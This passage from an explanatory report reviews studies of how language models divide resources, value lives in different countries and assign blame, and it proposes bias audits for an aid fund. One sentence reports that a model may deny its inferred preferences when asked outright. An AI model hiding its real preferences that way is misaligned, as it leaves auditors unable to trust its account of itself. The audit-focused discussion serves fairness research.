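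Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found the same preference for large totals in tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. They measured fairness with a lenient version of envy-freeness, which ignores any envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's bundle. Ben's envy in the example above would not count, because without the first good Ann's bundle is worth only 25 to him. On a scale where 1 means everyone passes this test, GPT-4o averaged 0.35, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.36 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.17, although they were prompted to be fair. Their allocations reached 92 to 94% of the largest possible total. A conventional algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction scored 1 and still reached 86%.

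### Newer models, judging their own shares

Both of those studies tested models from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave them a different role. Each model played one of four pirates and judged its own share of a treasure. The researchers compared its answers with those of 150 people who answered the same questions.

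The models were much stricter than people. People who could see everyone's share accepted 86% of shares worth about a quarter of the treasure or slightly less, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. But most of the models accepted envy-free divisions more readily than people did. More capable models did not match human judgement more closely. GPT-5.6-Terra's answers matched people's 61% of the time, while those of Phi-4, a much smaller model, matched 67%.

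Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees, or the treasure to disaster relief, made little systematic difference, but changing the question did. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three of the models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, these models mostly compared it with an equal fraction of the total or with other people's shares. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, except where the division was already envy-free. A designer can therefore choose a fairness criterion unintentionally through the wording of the question.

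In simulated climate talks, a party agent this strict would reject deals that the country it represents might accept. Newer models used as planners probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than GPT-4o did, but the pirate experiment does not show whether they would choose equality more often when dividing things among others.

### The value of a life in different countries

Treasure has no nationality, but climate damage and aid do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer how language models value different outcomes, including saving lives in different countries. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and repeated the questions. Then they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$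 that best fitted the answers:

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the gap in utility into a probability. The model chooses each outcome half the time when there is no gap, and chooses the higher-utility outcome 84% of the time when the gap equals the combined spread in the denominator. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and the largest models rarely chose in a cycle, with $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$.

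To compare countries, the researchers varied the number of lives $N$ and fitted a curve, $a\ln N+b$, for each country. Suppose $a$ is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and $b$ is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this exchange rate. They also implied a lower value for American lives than for Chinese ones, and for Chinese lives than for Pakistani ones. Because the curve is logarithmic, such rates are sensitive to small errors in the fit. In the example, a difference of 1.6 instead of 2.3 would halve the rate to about five.

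Critics objected to the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o compared lives in the same 11 countries on a scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair. On a scale without a neutral option, a ranking of countries reappeared. This is strong evidence that the exchange rates don't reflect a settled view about whose lives matter more. It doesn't prove that the model is neutral, since its developer may have trained it to answer "No preference", and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright.

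Whether the bias matters in practice depends on the planner's task. A planner that divides money can give two equally deserving applicants the same amount, but one that ranks requests has to put one of them first. The loss and damage fund can afford only about 21 of its 176 requests, so a bias that appears only when the model breaks a tie could still decide who gets a grant.

### The task, the language and the model's home country

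Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the forced choices with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made each choice part of a larger task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, a rate of ten lives to one in a school essay could be about four to one in a news article.

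The researchers also had the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people and which is more democratic. The rankings differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between tasks. Rewording the question, which they tested on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, made a significant difference in only 10% of cases. An auditor who varied only the wording, not the task, would miss most of the instability.

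On the subjective questions, Mistral's French model, the Chinese model Qwen and the American model Claude all leaned towards the Global South. This suggests that a delegation could not reliably predict a model's biases from its developer's nationality, although questions about cool people are very different from decisions about aid.

Applicants also write in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) scores models on a standard set of questions about justice in six languages, with 1 as a perfect score. In one set of results, Qwen3.5-27B scores 0.93 in English and 0.13 in Hindi, and in another it scores 0.87 in English and 0.93 in Hindi. Such a large reversal looks more like a problem with answer format than a different idea of justice in Hindi, but an applicant could lose a grant either way.

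No language model in these experiments divides the costs of climate action or an aid budget. The regional agents in JUSTICE do divide emission cuts, but they learn from a reward, so Biswas and colleagues can relate the unequal emissions to the goals in that reward. They suggest that the policy favouring the climate restrains developing regions that still need to grow, while the policy favouring the economy lets rich, high-emitting regions emit more.

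### Credit and blame

Dividing a bill by past emissions also means assigning blame. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and agents assign blame after taking a risk together. In the study, 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, played a game that 764 people had already played. Two players each choose one of nine positions. Positions further out offer more reward but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result. Each player then divides the credit or blame between the two of them.

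People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were less self-serving, with a gap of 0.031. Agents and people also treated risk-takers differently. The table shows how much extra responsibility players accepted if they had chosen a position four steps further out than their partner's, calculated from the slopes that Okada and colleagues report.

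| | Extra credit after a success | Extra blame after a capture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Agents | 0.20 | 0.14 |

People gave recklessness more weight in judging responsibility when things went wrong, while the agents gave it more weight when things went right. If party agents in a climate simulation followed the agents' pattern, those representing high emitters would accept less blame than people in the same position. The agents' views on responsibility were also only weakly related to how far they would compromise, whereas people who claimed more credit than blame tended to give their partner's interests less weight. The agent results come from one model with assigned attitudes to risk, and other models may behave differently.

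### Swapping the names

Supporters of machine allocation argue that an AI has no country and so no reason to favour one. The simplest way to test this is to swap the names on two files and see whether the shares change. Rozado (2026) ran a similar test on individuals in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Twenty models chose between two candidates for a loan, a transplant, asylum or some other benefit, then chose again after Rozado swapped the gender labels. A model that ignored gender would have picked women half the time, but overall the models picked them 56.4% of the time. Ethnicity made very little difference, but the models picked the candidate listed first 57.2% of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender.

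A fund could run the same audit on countries. Suppose a model divides $100m between B and C, and C's file gets $60m under its own name but $52m under B's. Changing only the name then changes the award by $8m. The fund could pay the average, $56m, which removes the effect for this pair. It could average over the order of the files in the same way, but 176 requests have too many possible orders to try them all, so the fund would have to sample them or have the model score each file separately.

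Countries are harder to disguise than loan applicants. Removing the gender field in Rozado's experiment lowered the women's share only to 54.1%, probably because first names still revealed gender. A file about a storm on an island of 400,000 people would likewise identify the country without naming it. A country's name also provides information that a planner may properly use, such as a recent hurricane that the file doesn't mention. Swapping the names of similar countries and telling the model to use only the facts in the file would reduce both problems.

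A planner that treats people the same regardless of their names may still be unfair. For example, one that always gives the money to whoever reports the largest benefit would reward exaggeration.

### Fixed criteria and panels of models

Governments could instead choose the criterion themselves and have the model apply it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when negotiating every case would take too many resources, an AI could use welfare weights agreed in advance, with equal weights as a reasonable default. The evidence on whether models keep to a stated criterion is mixed. When Cookson and colleagues defined their lenient envy test in the prompt and called it fairness, the models' scores improved somewhat. Presenting the test as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness, worked better for GPT-4o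 and Gemini. Those two models no longer sacrificed the criterion when it conflicted with a large total, although Claude still did.

Once governments can write their criterion as a formula, an ordinary program can apply it and give the same answer every time. A language model would be more useful earlier, reading applications and turning them into figures such as an exposure score. Applicants' names, the order of the applications and the language they are written in could distort those figures too, and the formula would pass the distortion on.

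Another proposal is to consult several models, which would expose the quirks of any one of them, as when GPT-4o and Gemini chose opposite ends of the same menu. It would not remove a bias that they share. Mazeika and colleagues found that the inferred values of larger models are more alike, and when Trhlik and colleagues asked five models the question without a surrounding task, each leaned further towards the Global North than its own average. If five models each set C's grant $4m too low, their average is also $4m too low. A panel is therefore most useful when its models disagree, because the board can then see which files need a person's attention.

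A fund could test whether models would allocate its grants fairly and consistently by using requests it already has. The board would first choose a criterion, and human assessors would agree on the figures in each file, so that an ordinary program could calculate the correct grants. Current models would then work out the grants from the original documents many times, while testers varied the names, the order, the language and the surrounding task. Several officials would assess the same files separately, because their answers would vary too.

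The case for using the model would be strong if its grants stayed within a margin the board had set beforehand, say 2%, and its errors were smaller than the officials'. A steady bias against one country would matter more than errors scattered in both directions. If country C's grant still depended on the country's name after the board had fixed the criterion and the facts, that model would not be impartial.
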